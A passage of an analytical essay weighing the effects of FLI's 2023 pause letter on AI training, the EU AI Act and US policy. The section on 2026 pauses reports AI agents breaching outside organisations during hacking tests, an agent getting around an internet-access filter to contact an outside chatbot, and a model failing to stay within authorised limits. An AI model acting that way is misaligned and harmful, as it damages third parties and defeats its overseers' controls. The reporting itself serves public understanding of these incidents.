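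The calculation has two weaknesses. If the chips ran at 60% of their maximum, the run would have taken only about 61 days. It could then have started in early October, but only if Google published its results on the day training ended. Epoch AI also based its compute figure partly on guesses about the same hardware, so the length of the run is not independent evidence. Still, Google very probably spent part of those six months training a model that used more compute than GPT-4.

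The other candidates are harder to judge. Inflection trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at similar efficiency would have taken about a month, so the whole run could have come after September. The run used about half as much compute as GPT-4's, and Inflection ranked the model second in the world. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating compute to performance, using models whose compute was known, and read off a value for the new model. It then took the median across tests. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo's estimated 5% lead over GPT-4 in compute is therefore meaningless, and Claude 3 Opus could have used either more compute than GPT-4 or much less.

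### Compute and power

Even exact compute figures would not fully answer the question, because compute is only a rough measure of how powerful a model is, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Inflection claimed that Inflection-2.5 reached over 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of GPT-4's training compute. If that is right, a company could have nearly matched GPT-4 while staying well under a threshold set at GPT-4's compute.

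OpenAI advertised GPT-4 Turbo in November as cheaper and "more capable" than its predecessor. If it trained the model over the summer, it may have broken the pause as FLI worded it, even though Altman was truthfully saying at the time that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. But "more capable" is a marketing phrase, and part of the improvement was that the model could take in longer texts.

A finished model can also become more useful without another large training run. Plugins did this for GPT-4, and a limit on training would not have covered them. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define the systems it covers, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He said a threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate.

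### Money and products

Commercial activity, like the training runs, suggests that companies did not slow down. In his six-month review, Hurst observed that more companies had joined the race. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) described the supposed pause as "more like a firing gun" and noted that Meta and Amazon had shifted their priorities towards AI. On 25 September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

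FLI had not asked investors to stop investing or companies to stop selling chatbots, so none of this violated the pause, but it does show that the people with the most money at stake did not expect one. A burst of investment after ChatGPT's success is weak evidence for the separate charge that the letter itself made the race faster.

### Cover for caution

Companies that sped up in 2023 might have sped up even more without the letter, so their visible activity doesn't rule out an effect. Peter Reiner, the psychiatry professor who signed early, told Struckman and Kupiec that "the pause letter gives some cover to companies for being cautious." A manager who wanted another month of testing could point to the letter and its famous signatories and look prudent instead of slow.

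The idea is plausible, but the students' other interviews give good reasons to doubt the effect was large. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely, partly because companies did not trust each other to stop. Cover from critics does little for a company that fears losing its market to a rival. Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in their way.

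Altman's behaviour doesn't fit Reiner's idea very well either. If OpenAI had wanted to use the letter as cover, he could have told the Senate that the absence of a GPT-5 run was a response to public concern. Instead, he criticised the letter. He may have been more receptive in private, and employees below him could have used the letter in arguments that never reached him.

Internal records could confirm Reiner's suspicion. The best evidence would be a training or release schedule from before 28 March 2023, a later version showing a delay, and a message citing the letter as a reason. Testimony from several people who took part in such a decision would also help, particularly if they had since left the company and had no reason to flatter it. A delay alone would prove little, since outsiders could not distinguish it from one caused by a chip shortage or a disappointing test run.

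### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some training more than three years after the letter. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

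Anthropic had a similar problem. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the company's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

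OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By the end of the month it had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in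 internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The companies attributed these pauses to incidents and test results from 2026, not to the pause letter. The pauses also differ from what FLI proposed, because each company stopped only some of its own work, after something had gone wrong, and without fixing the length in advance. They are closer to the kind of pause Altman told the Senate to expect when he rejected the letter in May 2023.

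## The European Parliament's reply and the AI Act

On 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after the pause letter became widely known, twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter in reply. They were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and promised to include rules for the most powerful models. The Act now contains such rules, but FLI had been lobbying for rules of this kind since 2022, and Parliament's chief negotiators had proposed a version two weeks before the pause letter became public.

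### The letter of 17 April 2023

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each adopt an amended version before they negotiate a final text. In Parliament, members called rapporteurs lead the drafting, and shadow rapporteurs negotiate for the other political groups.

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were the AI Act's rapporteurs. Both signed *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), along with eight shadow rapporteurs and two members who had drafted other committees' opinions on the Act. The twelve came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

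The MEPs opened by writing that AI had progressed faster and less predictably than policymakers expected, and that the sudden public access to powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". The draft Act covered particular high-risk uses, and they were now convinced that powerful general-purpose systems needed rules too. They mentioned FLI only after making these points. They "took note" of the pause letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its "core message", that the rapid evolution of powerful AI needed "significant political attention".

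That was a generous summary, since FLI's central demand was a halt to training, and the members did not support one. They made a promise and several requests of their own:

- They would write rules for foundation models (the term then current for general-purpose AI models) within the AI Act.
- Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden should convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI.
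- The heads of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council should settle an agenda for the summit at their next meeting.
- Companies should be more open with regulators and keep control of what they were building.
- Other countries, including undemocratic ones, should show restraint.

Agence Europe put the call for a summit in its headline, *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. FLI had not asked for a summit in the pause letter. Neither von der Leyen nor Biden convened one, but the British government hosted a summit on AI safety that November.

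In a separate comment on the pause letter, quoted by Fox News, Tudorache said that FLI's call, "although unnecessarily alarmist", was "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue".

### What the members' letter proves

The reply is strong documentary evidence of a link to the pause letter. The members who controlled Parliament's draft named the letter in a signed text twenty days after wide coverage began. They put the word "Therefore" between their agreement with its "core message" and their list of commitments, so the letter was at least part of their stated reason for acting.

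Several outsiders made the same connection. Fox News described the members' letter as "almost in direct response" to FLI's. The trade-press article *Europe gets a bit more concerned about AI* reported that the pause letter had prompted the members' letter, and the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung called it a reaction when introducing its event *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*. All three were probably just interpreting the same text, so they add little independent evidence.

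The reply is good evidence that the pause letter led these members to write publicly about AI in April. It is much weaker evidence that the letter led them to regulate general-purpose models, because they gave the arrival of powerful AI as their reason for that before they mentioned FLI. Tudorache's word "another" also implies that he had seen earlier signals. The members could have sincerely acknowledged the letter even if they had already planned to regulate these models.

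Other pressures were growing. The technology news site TNW reported that France, Spain and Italy had opened investigations into ChatGPT over data privacy, and that Italy had temporarily banned it. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), the members published their letter after a group of AI experts urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI.

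### General-purpose AI in the drafts before the pause letter

The Commission's April 2021 proposal set requirements for specific uses of AI, such as biometric identification. Models with no particular use did not fit this scheme, and the Mozilla Foundation later wrote that the proposal had "effectively exempted" their developers from several requirements.

The exemption would have shifted work from model developers to their customers. For example, a small company might build a tool for sorting job applications on top of a large American model. If the law covered only the finished tool, the small company would have to show that the tool was accurate and unbiased, although only the American developer would know how it had trained the model.

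FLI took up this problem a year before the pause letter. In March 2022, Max Tegmark told a parliamentary hearing that general-purpose systems should have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to Jones's *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (2022). In May, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed whole articles for the law that would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database, and pass an assessment involving an outside body before release. That October, ten civil-society organisations argued for duties on developers in another FLI letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

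Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI while it chaired the Council, and France was already revising it by the time FLI published its paper. FLI's lobbying still seems to have worked. According to a Politico report summarised by NEWS.am, most observers agreed that FLI had been effective in Brussels, and its arguments had prevailed over those of Google and Microsoft.

The Council adopted its version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted some of the requirements for high-risk systems to apply to general-purpose AI too, but left the Commission to work out how. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, described this in *Byte by byte* (2023) as postponing the hard questions. Its *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) described a "fierce" offensive by large technology companies against including general-purpose AI in the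 Act.

Parliament's position hardened over the same period. In May 2022 Tudorache rejected arguments for excluding certain types of AI from the law but assured vendors of general-purpose systems that they would bear no "regulatory burden", as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reported. In February 2023 he and Benifei circulated a draft that treated AI-generated text as high-risk if people could mistake it for human writing, according to PYMNTS.

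On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the two rapporteurs went much further and proposed that developers of general-purpose AI submit their systems to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. Developers would also have to look for biases in their training data and document any risks they could not reduce. The next day, Meyer (2023) described these plans in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* and judged that they would clearly cover GPT-4.

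The pause letter cannot explain this change, because FLI had not yet published it. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, whose popularity had surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

### What changed in April

Negotiations continued for six weeks after the rapporteurs' proposal, so the pause letter could still have affected the details. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that it was clear the law would cover models like the one behind ChatGPT, but not how.

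The timing of one change is consistent with the letter having had an influence. IAPP's *AI Act sets rules for 'foundational,' 'general purpose' AI models* (2023) reported that by 24 April the draft distinguished foundation models from other general-purpose AI and gave their developers stricter duties. The members had promised such rules a week earlier. But much of the substance predated the letter. The definition of a foundation model quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher is nearly the same as the rapporteurs' 14 March definition of general-purpose AI, with "model" in place of "system" and "distinctive tasks" in place of "tasks".

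FLI is an unlikely source for the new distinction. The pause letter does not contain it, and Gstrein and colleagues note that FLI, in a paper for the final negotiations, recommended including foundation models in the definition of general-purpose AI.

The experts' call that SiliconANGLE mentioned more closely matches what Parliament was drafting. Researchers from the AI Now Institute and several other organisations led it, and 57 people and institutions joined them. They argued that developers make decisions about data and design that later users cannot correct, so the law should hold developers responsible and not let them avoid this with a standard disclaimer. But lawmakers were already moving partly in this direction, and the group recommended the Council's existing definition as a model.

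Brussels reporters attributed Parliament's activity in those weeks to new technology. Its committees postponed a vote planned for 26 April, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributed the delay to systems like ChatGPT. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* likewise reported that new AI systems had led the rapporteurs to look at general-purpose AI, and that some members had wanted a separate law for it.

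Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Developers of foundation models would have to test their models, reduce risks and control data quality, according to Bird & Bird's *Committees to vote on Compromise Amendments*. Systems such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that their output was AI-generated, include safeguards against illegal content, and come with summaries of copyrighted training data, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament also wanted a new, independent AI Office.

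The adopted text required this office to issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run and to keep a record of known ones. This resembles FLI's demand for tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and Meyer did not mention a similar provision in his account of the March proposals. If the pause letter changed any provision of Parliament's text, this is the most plausible one. But Meyer's short news article could easily have left it out, and FLI's lobbyists could have suggested it without an open letter. A dated draft showing that the provision first appeared in April would strengthen the case for the letter's influence, and testimony from the person who added it would be stronger evidence.

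Without the pause letter, FLI would still have been lobbying in Brussels, with staff who knew the negotiators and had drafted articles for them. FLI may therefore have influenced the AI Act considerably even if the letter did not.

### The compute threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues*, published in July 2023, called the two institutions' proposals a "solid foundation" and praised Parliament for placing most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems.

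In the autumn, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach in the negotiations, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Two European start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had been lobbying their governments, and Social Europe described them as unexpected support for the large American companies. So in June, strict rules were not certain to survive.

Spain, which then chaired the Council, offered a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All developers of general-purpose models would have "only very limited obligations", such as evaluating the model and documenting how they had trained it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers. The proposal presumed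 that a model had the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, and the final Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Spanish threshold would have excluded both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while the final one covers Gemini Ultra and probably GPT-4, which used roughly twice the threshold amount of computation.

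The EU's threshold is therefore close to GPT-4, the model FLI had used to define its pause. FLI had also suggested in its March FAQ that computation could serve as a proxy for a model's power. The letter may have influenced the threshold, but there are other good explanations. Biden's executive order of 30 October had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Spain may well have taken the number from there. The Spanish draft also defined "high-impact capabilities" as those matching or exceeding the most advanced models. Since GPT-4 was the obvious benchmark in 2023, anyone converting that definition into a number would have arrived at a threshold close to GPT-4.

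The Council's note explains the compromise without mentioning the pause letter. The letter had added to public alarm, which could still have made it harder for governments to drop the rules altogether. But by December the extinction statement, the British summit and the American order had added to that alarm too, and the March letter's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

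The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

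Withdrawal is the closest thing in the Act to a pause, but it applies only to models already on the market. FLI wanted to stop training, but the Act lets a company start a training run of any size without the Commission's permission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. In March 2025, people who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that a draft of the code made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025)). Meyer (2025) reported that the negotiators feared the EU was giving in to American companies and the Trump administration.

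The final code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk in every case, including loss of control over a model, which was one of the main fears in the pause letter. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the letter, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. He links the two documents, but he was among the world's best-known AI researchers and might well have been appointed even if he had not signed the letter.

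### FLI's demands and the final Act

The table compares what FLI asked for in March 2023 with the AI Act.

| FLI's demand | The AI Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | No limit on training | No |
| New regulatory authorities for AI | An AI Office inside the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models | Yes |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, but it does not track data centres | Partly |
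| Provenance and watermarking | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but no means of tracing leaked models | Mostly |
| Auditing and certification | Developers must evaluate the largest models but do not need a certificate from an outside body | Partly |
| Liability for harm | Fines but no compensation for victims; the Commission abandoned its separate liability directive in 2025 | No |
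| Public funding for safety research | No such funding | No |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None | No |

The matches are weak evidence of the pause letter's influence, because most have older origins. The Commission's 2021 proposal already required people to disclose deepfakes, and FLI had asked for registration and outside assessment in its 2022 paper. The notification rule is the most distinctive match, since few laws before 2023 based government oversight on the amount of computation in a training run. FLI most clearly lost on outside certification. It asked for an independent check before release in its 2022 paper and for certification in the pause letter, but the final Act lets developers of even the largest models assess themselves.

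## Hearings and executive action in Washington

The best-known American response to the pause letter is a short discussion at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. FLI cited this discussion in its newsletter as evidence of the letter's impact, and Max Tegmark later pointed to the Senate's hearings as a sign that the letter had worked. Senators did ask about the letter, and it may have helped one or two of its supporters get invitations from lawmakers, but there is very little evidence that it shaped American policy.

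### The discussion on 16 May

The hearing was the first in a series on AI held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

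According to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the session lasted almost three hours and nobody mentioned the letter until near the end. Hawley listed the harms he had heard about, from lost jobs to damaged elections. He then said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked the witnesses whether those leaders were right.

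Marcus corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed the letter, including himself, and that they wanted to stop only systems like GPT-5. But when Hawley asked whether he endorsed the six-month moratorium, Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He preferred a moratorium on releasing products to something like 100 million people until their makers had presented a good safety case, an argument open to outside review that the benefits outweigh the harms. He was not sure that OpenAI needed to pause work on its next model.

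Altman rejected a pause, and Montgomery wanted companies to spend the time on ethics and responsible technology instead. Hawley asked her whether a pause wouldn't help companies develop safety standards, and she said she was not sure how practical it was. Hawley then picked up on the word "practicality" to propose letting people sue AI companies in federal court.

A few minutes later Blumenthal returned to the moratorium and warned against it. He said that other countries would not wait and that he would be "very, very worried" about a complete halt. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed, and said he had signed the letter to call attention to the problems and to get more effort put into trustworthy AI.

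No one at the hearing, including the signatory, defended the letter's central demand. Still, a senior senator knew of the letter seven weeks after its publication and thought it worth a question. He may not have read it, since he got both the number of signatures and the scope of the pause wrong. The summary Senator Josh Hawley's office published that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), covered privacy, manipulation, elections and lawsuits but did not mention the letter.

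FLI also sent the subcommittee a three-page memorandum, dated 15 May, which Blumenthal entered into the record along with material from seven other contributors. Including a document in the record doesn't show that a senator read it, since one of those contributors, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supplied a report of more than 1,200 pages.

### What the rest of the hearing was about

Discussion of the letter and a pause takes up roughly 900 of the nearly 30,000 words in the hearing record, or about 3%. By similarly rough counts, jobs received about as much space, copyright and payment for musicians and newspapers somewhat more, and elections about twice as much. Licences for AI developers and a possible new regulator received several times as much space as the letter and a pause, and most of the thirteen senators who asked questions discussed them.

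Many of the questions came from experiments that the senators or their staff had done with ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked for a tweet about long queues at a polling station in Minnesota, and the result gave voters an invented address. Marsha Blackburn had asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and wanted to know how OpenAI would pay the artists ChatGPT imitated. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. These experiments needed only a chatbot or a voice-cloning program, so the senators could have done them even if FLI had never published the letter.

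Altman, who had not signed the letter, was the first to propose licensing at the hearing. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might combine licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared this with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Altman agreed, and told another senator that he would create an agency able to grant and revoke licences. Marcus also supported an agency, but Montgomery resisted because IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

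FLI took up licensing only after the pause letter. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), by FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice, backed a federal licensing system "similar to that proposed jointly" by Blumenthal and Hawley. The documents show FLI endorsing the senators' licensing plan, but they don't show that the senators took it from FLI.

Human extinction hardly came up at the May hearing, although many people credit the letter with making it a respectable subject. Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered at length about employment. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman still spoke only of "significant harm to the world". The exception was John Kennedy, a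 Republican from Louisiana, who told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone and asked each of them for two or three reforms.

### Why the subcommittee held it

No senator gave the letter as a reason for the hearing. Blumenthal said the public had been fascinated with GPT and similar tools "for several months", which dates the interest to ChatGPT. His main argument, which he later called "precisely the reason we are here today", was that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, also began with social media. The committee had approved four bills on the online abuse of children the week before.

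The letter could have added to the senators' sense of urgency, but Congress was already holding hearings on AI. Committees in both the Senate and the House held hearings on 8 March, six days before the release of GPT-4 and about three weeks before the letter became widely known. On the morning of 16 May itself, the Senate's homeland security committee was holding a hearing on the government's use of AI, as Alex Padilla of California mentioned. By late July the Judiciary Committee alone had held five that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023).

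A Senate hearing with the head of OpenAI was therefore likely in 2023 with or without the letter. Tegmark may be right that the letter made politicians more comfortable asking about AI, but the only support for this in the record of the 16 May hearing is Hawley's question, which came well over two hours in.

### Signatories as witnesses

The letter probably had little to do with Marcus's invitation. Blumenthal introduced him as a scientist, author and entrepreneur, known for predicting the weaknesses of current AI, and did not mention that he had signed the letter. Hawley seemed not to know that he had. Marcus told the hearing that he had turned from technical questions to policy in mid-February, after Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market even though the chatbot had urged a journalist to get divorced. That was more than a month before FLI published the letter.

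Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both advised FLI on the letter's text, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Blumenthal's introductions again listed scientific achievements, and he added that Russell's work had shaped the EU's AI Act (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, 2024). Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) wrote that he had worked in the field for more than 40 years and had spent the last decade on how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. A Senate office looking for experts on AI risk could easily have found both men without a list of signatories.

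The letter might still have helped by making their worries public. This is more plausible for Bengio, who was famous for building AI systems rather than for warning about them. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he attributed his concern to the technology, writing that surprising advances had led him and other leading researchers to revise their estimates of when AI would match human abilities.

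Neither Bengio nor Russell asked for a pause in his opening statement. Bengio wanted licences, independent audits, far more safety research, and work on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control. Russell supported licensing and a national agency. He also wanted a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, automatic recall of systems that break the rules, and a kill switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

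Russell also told the senators his story of the aliens' email and said that humanity was now back in the office, without saying what had brought it back. He did not place the return after the pause letter until his anniversary statement two months later. He may have believed this all along, but he wrote the statement for the letter's publisher.

In July Blumenthal said again that he did not expect a pause, and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. But he was now much more willing to talk about extinction, and in his opening remarks he said that many experts had described it as a danger. A forum post, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* (2023), remarked on how much of the hearing dealt with existential risk. Researchers and company leaders had signed the extinction statement on 30 May, between the two hearings, and the July panel consisted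 of three people who took the danger seriously. Both are more immediate explanations for the attention to extinction than the March letter. Blumenthal thought his voice-cloning demonstration had fed the public's fears.

The series continued on 12 September with the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*. The three witnesses, none of them an organiser of the letter, were Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist and a law professor, according to Miller's transcript for Tech Policy Press.

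The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings between senators and invited guests. Elon Musk attended, but so did Altman and the heads of several other large technology companies, and Musk was prominent enough to be invited even if he had not signed the letter.

Of the forum invitations, Tegmark's is the most likely to have resulted from the letter. He attended the 24 October forum on innovation, and in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) he introduced himself to senators as a professor at MIT and the president of FLI. The copy he published through FLI contains five recommendations for American policy. Tegmark already had some public profile before the pause letter, but the letter had made FLI far more famous, and Schumer's staff almost certainly knew about it. An email from one of them explaining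 the guest list would settle whether the letter led to his invitation.

The forums provided access, but they did not lead to anything like FLI's programme. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy "roadmap" that recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year, but did not recommend a pause.

### A bill on liability

The clearest example of a policy emerging from the hearings is the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from being sued over what their users post. The bill would have clarified that this protection does not cover AI companies for what their models generate. FLI had asked for liability for harm caused by AI, so the bill partly matches the letter.

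Blumenthal said in July that he and Hawley had proposed the bill in response to witnesses at earlier hearings, who had said that Section 230 should not apply to AI. He had also told the May hearing that he had wanted to abolish Section 230 altogether some 15 years earlier. The letter is therefore not needed to explain the bill, which did not pass in that Congress.

FLI kept trying to influence legislation. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, published on the day of the July hearing, Aguirre (2023) urged Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately and offered five principles for doing so. As in Brussels, any success of that lobbying would be only partly attributable to the letter.

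### From the White House meeting to the July commitments

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 4 May 2023. The meeting came just over five weeks after the letter first received wide coverage and seven weeks after the release of GPT-4, so either could have prompted it. The White House had also been working on AI policy since before ChatGPT, and its public announcement mentioned neither FLI nor a pause.

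Some of what the White House announced that day predated the letter. The government awarded $140 million for seven new AI research institutes through a grant competition that began well before March. Several companies also agreed to let hackers test their models in public at a convention in August. The meeting itself would have been quicker to arrange, so the letter more likely affected its timing than the content of the announcements.

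On 21 July seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. At a hearing four days later, Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". Russell told the hearing that the government should go further and order companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

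The promises about testing applied only to models more powerful than those already released, which the text said included GPT-4. FLI had proposed almost the same threshold. The letter may have influenced the companies' choice, but they also had an obvious reason of their own to favor this threshold, since it exempted everything they were already selling. They also promised only to test models above it, whereas FLI wanted to stop the training of such models.

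These commitments match FLI's demands for watermarking and auditing more closely than anything Congress did that year. Neither idea was unique to FLI. Blumenthal had asked for testing and independent access to models in his opening statement in May, and Altman had immediately accepted independent audits. By July, companies could agree to these measures without giving up much.

### The executive order

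President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He told dozens of federal agencies to write guidance, hire experts or study the effects of AI in their fields. Most of the order dealt with subjects that many groups had been lobbying on for years, such as discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI.

One part of Biden's executive order closely resembled FLI's unusual demand for tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of its safety tests. They also had to report any cluster of linked computers in one data centre that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

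The two figures fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold for models in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The government would therefore learn both about very large training runs and about most of the places where a company could complete one within a month. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took only about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, so a company could have trained a model several times larger without reporting it. Above the threshold, a company had to report its plans but did not need permission to carry them out.

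The compute threshold in Biden's reporting rule is the best evidence that the letter had any influence on American policy, but it is weak evidence. The executive order does not mention the letter. Altman had suggested a compute threshold to the Senate in May, and researchers were proposing the same thing that summer. A reporting rule was also much easier to justify legally than a ban on training, because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

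A film's influence on Biden's executive order on AI is better documented than the pause letter's. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed was partly joking, and Biden's staff had been drafting policy for months. Nobody of Reed's rank is known to have named the letter as a reason for the order.

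The letter could also have had an indirect effect by adding to public alarm, but as with the AI Act, this effect cannot be separated from those of ChatGPT, the extinction statement and other causes. The executive order would very probably have been issued without the letter, though perhaps with less attention to the largest models.

### What remained after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The duty to report large training runs and computing clusters had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it.

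Some of the work continued after the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models in cooperation with their developers. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The July commitments did not depend on the order, so the revocation did not affect them, but nobody could enforce them.

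The table compares FLI's demands with what the federal government did in 2023 and what happened to it later.

| FLI's demand | Closest federal step in 2023 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | None | Nothing to revoke |
| New regulatory authorities for AI | A testing institute with no power to regulate | Renamed and kept |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Compulsory reporting under the executive order | Ended |
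| Provenance and watermarking | A promise by companies, and an order to write federal guidance | Voluntary |
| Auditing and certification | Testing promised by companies, with compulsory reporting of some results | Compulsory reporting ended |
| Liability for harm | A Senate bill that did not pass | Nothing to revoke |
| Public funding for safety research | Grants for AI institutes, only partly for safety, and a plan to share computing power with researchers | The sharing scheme continued |
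| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Studies of the effects on workers | No new institution |

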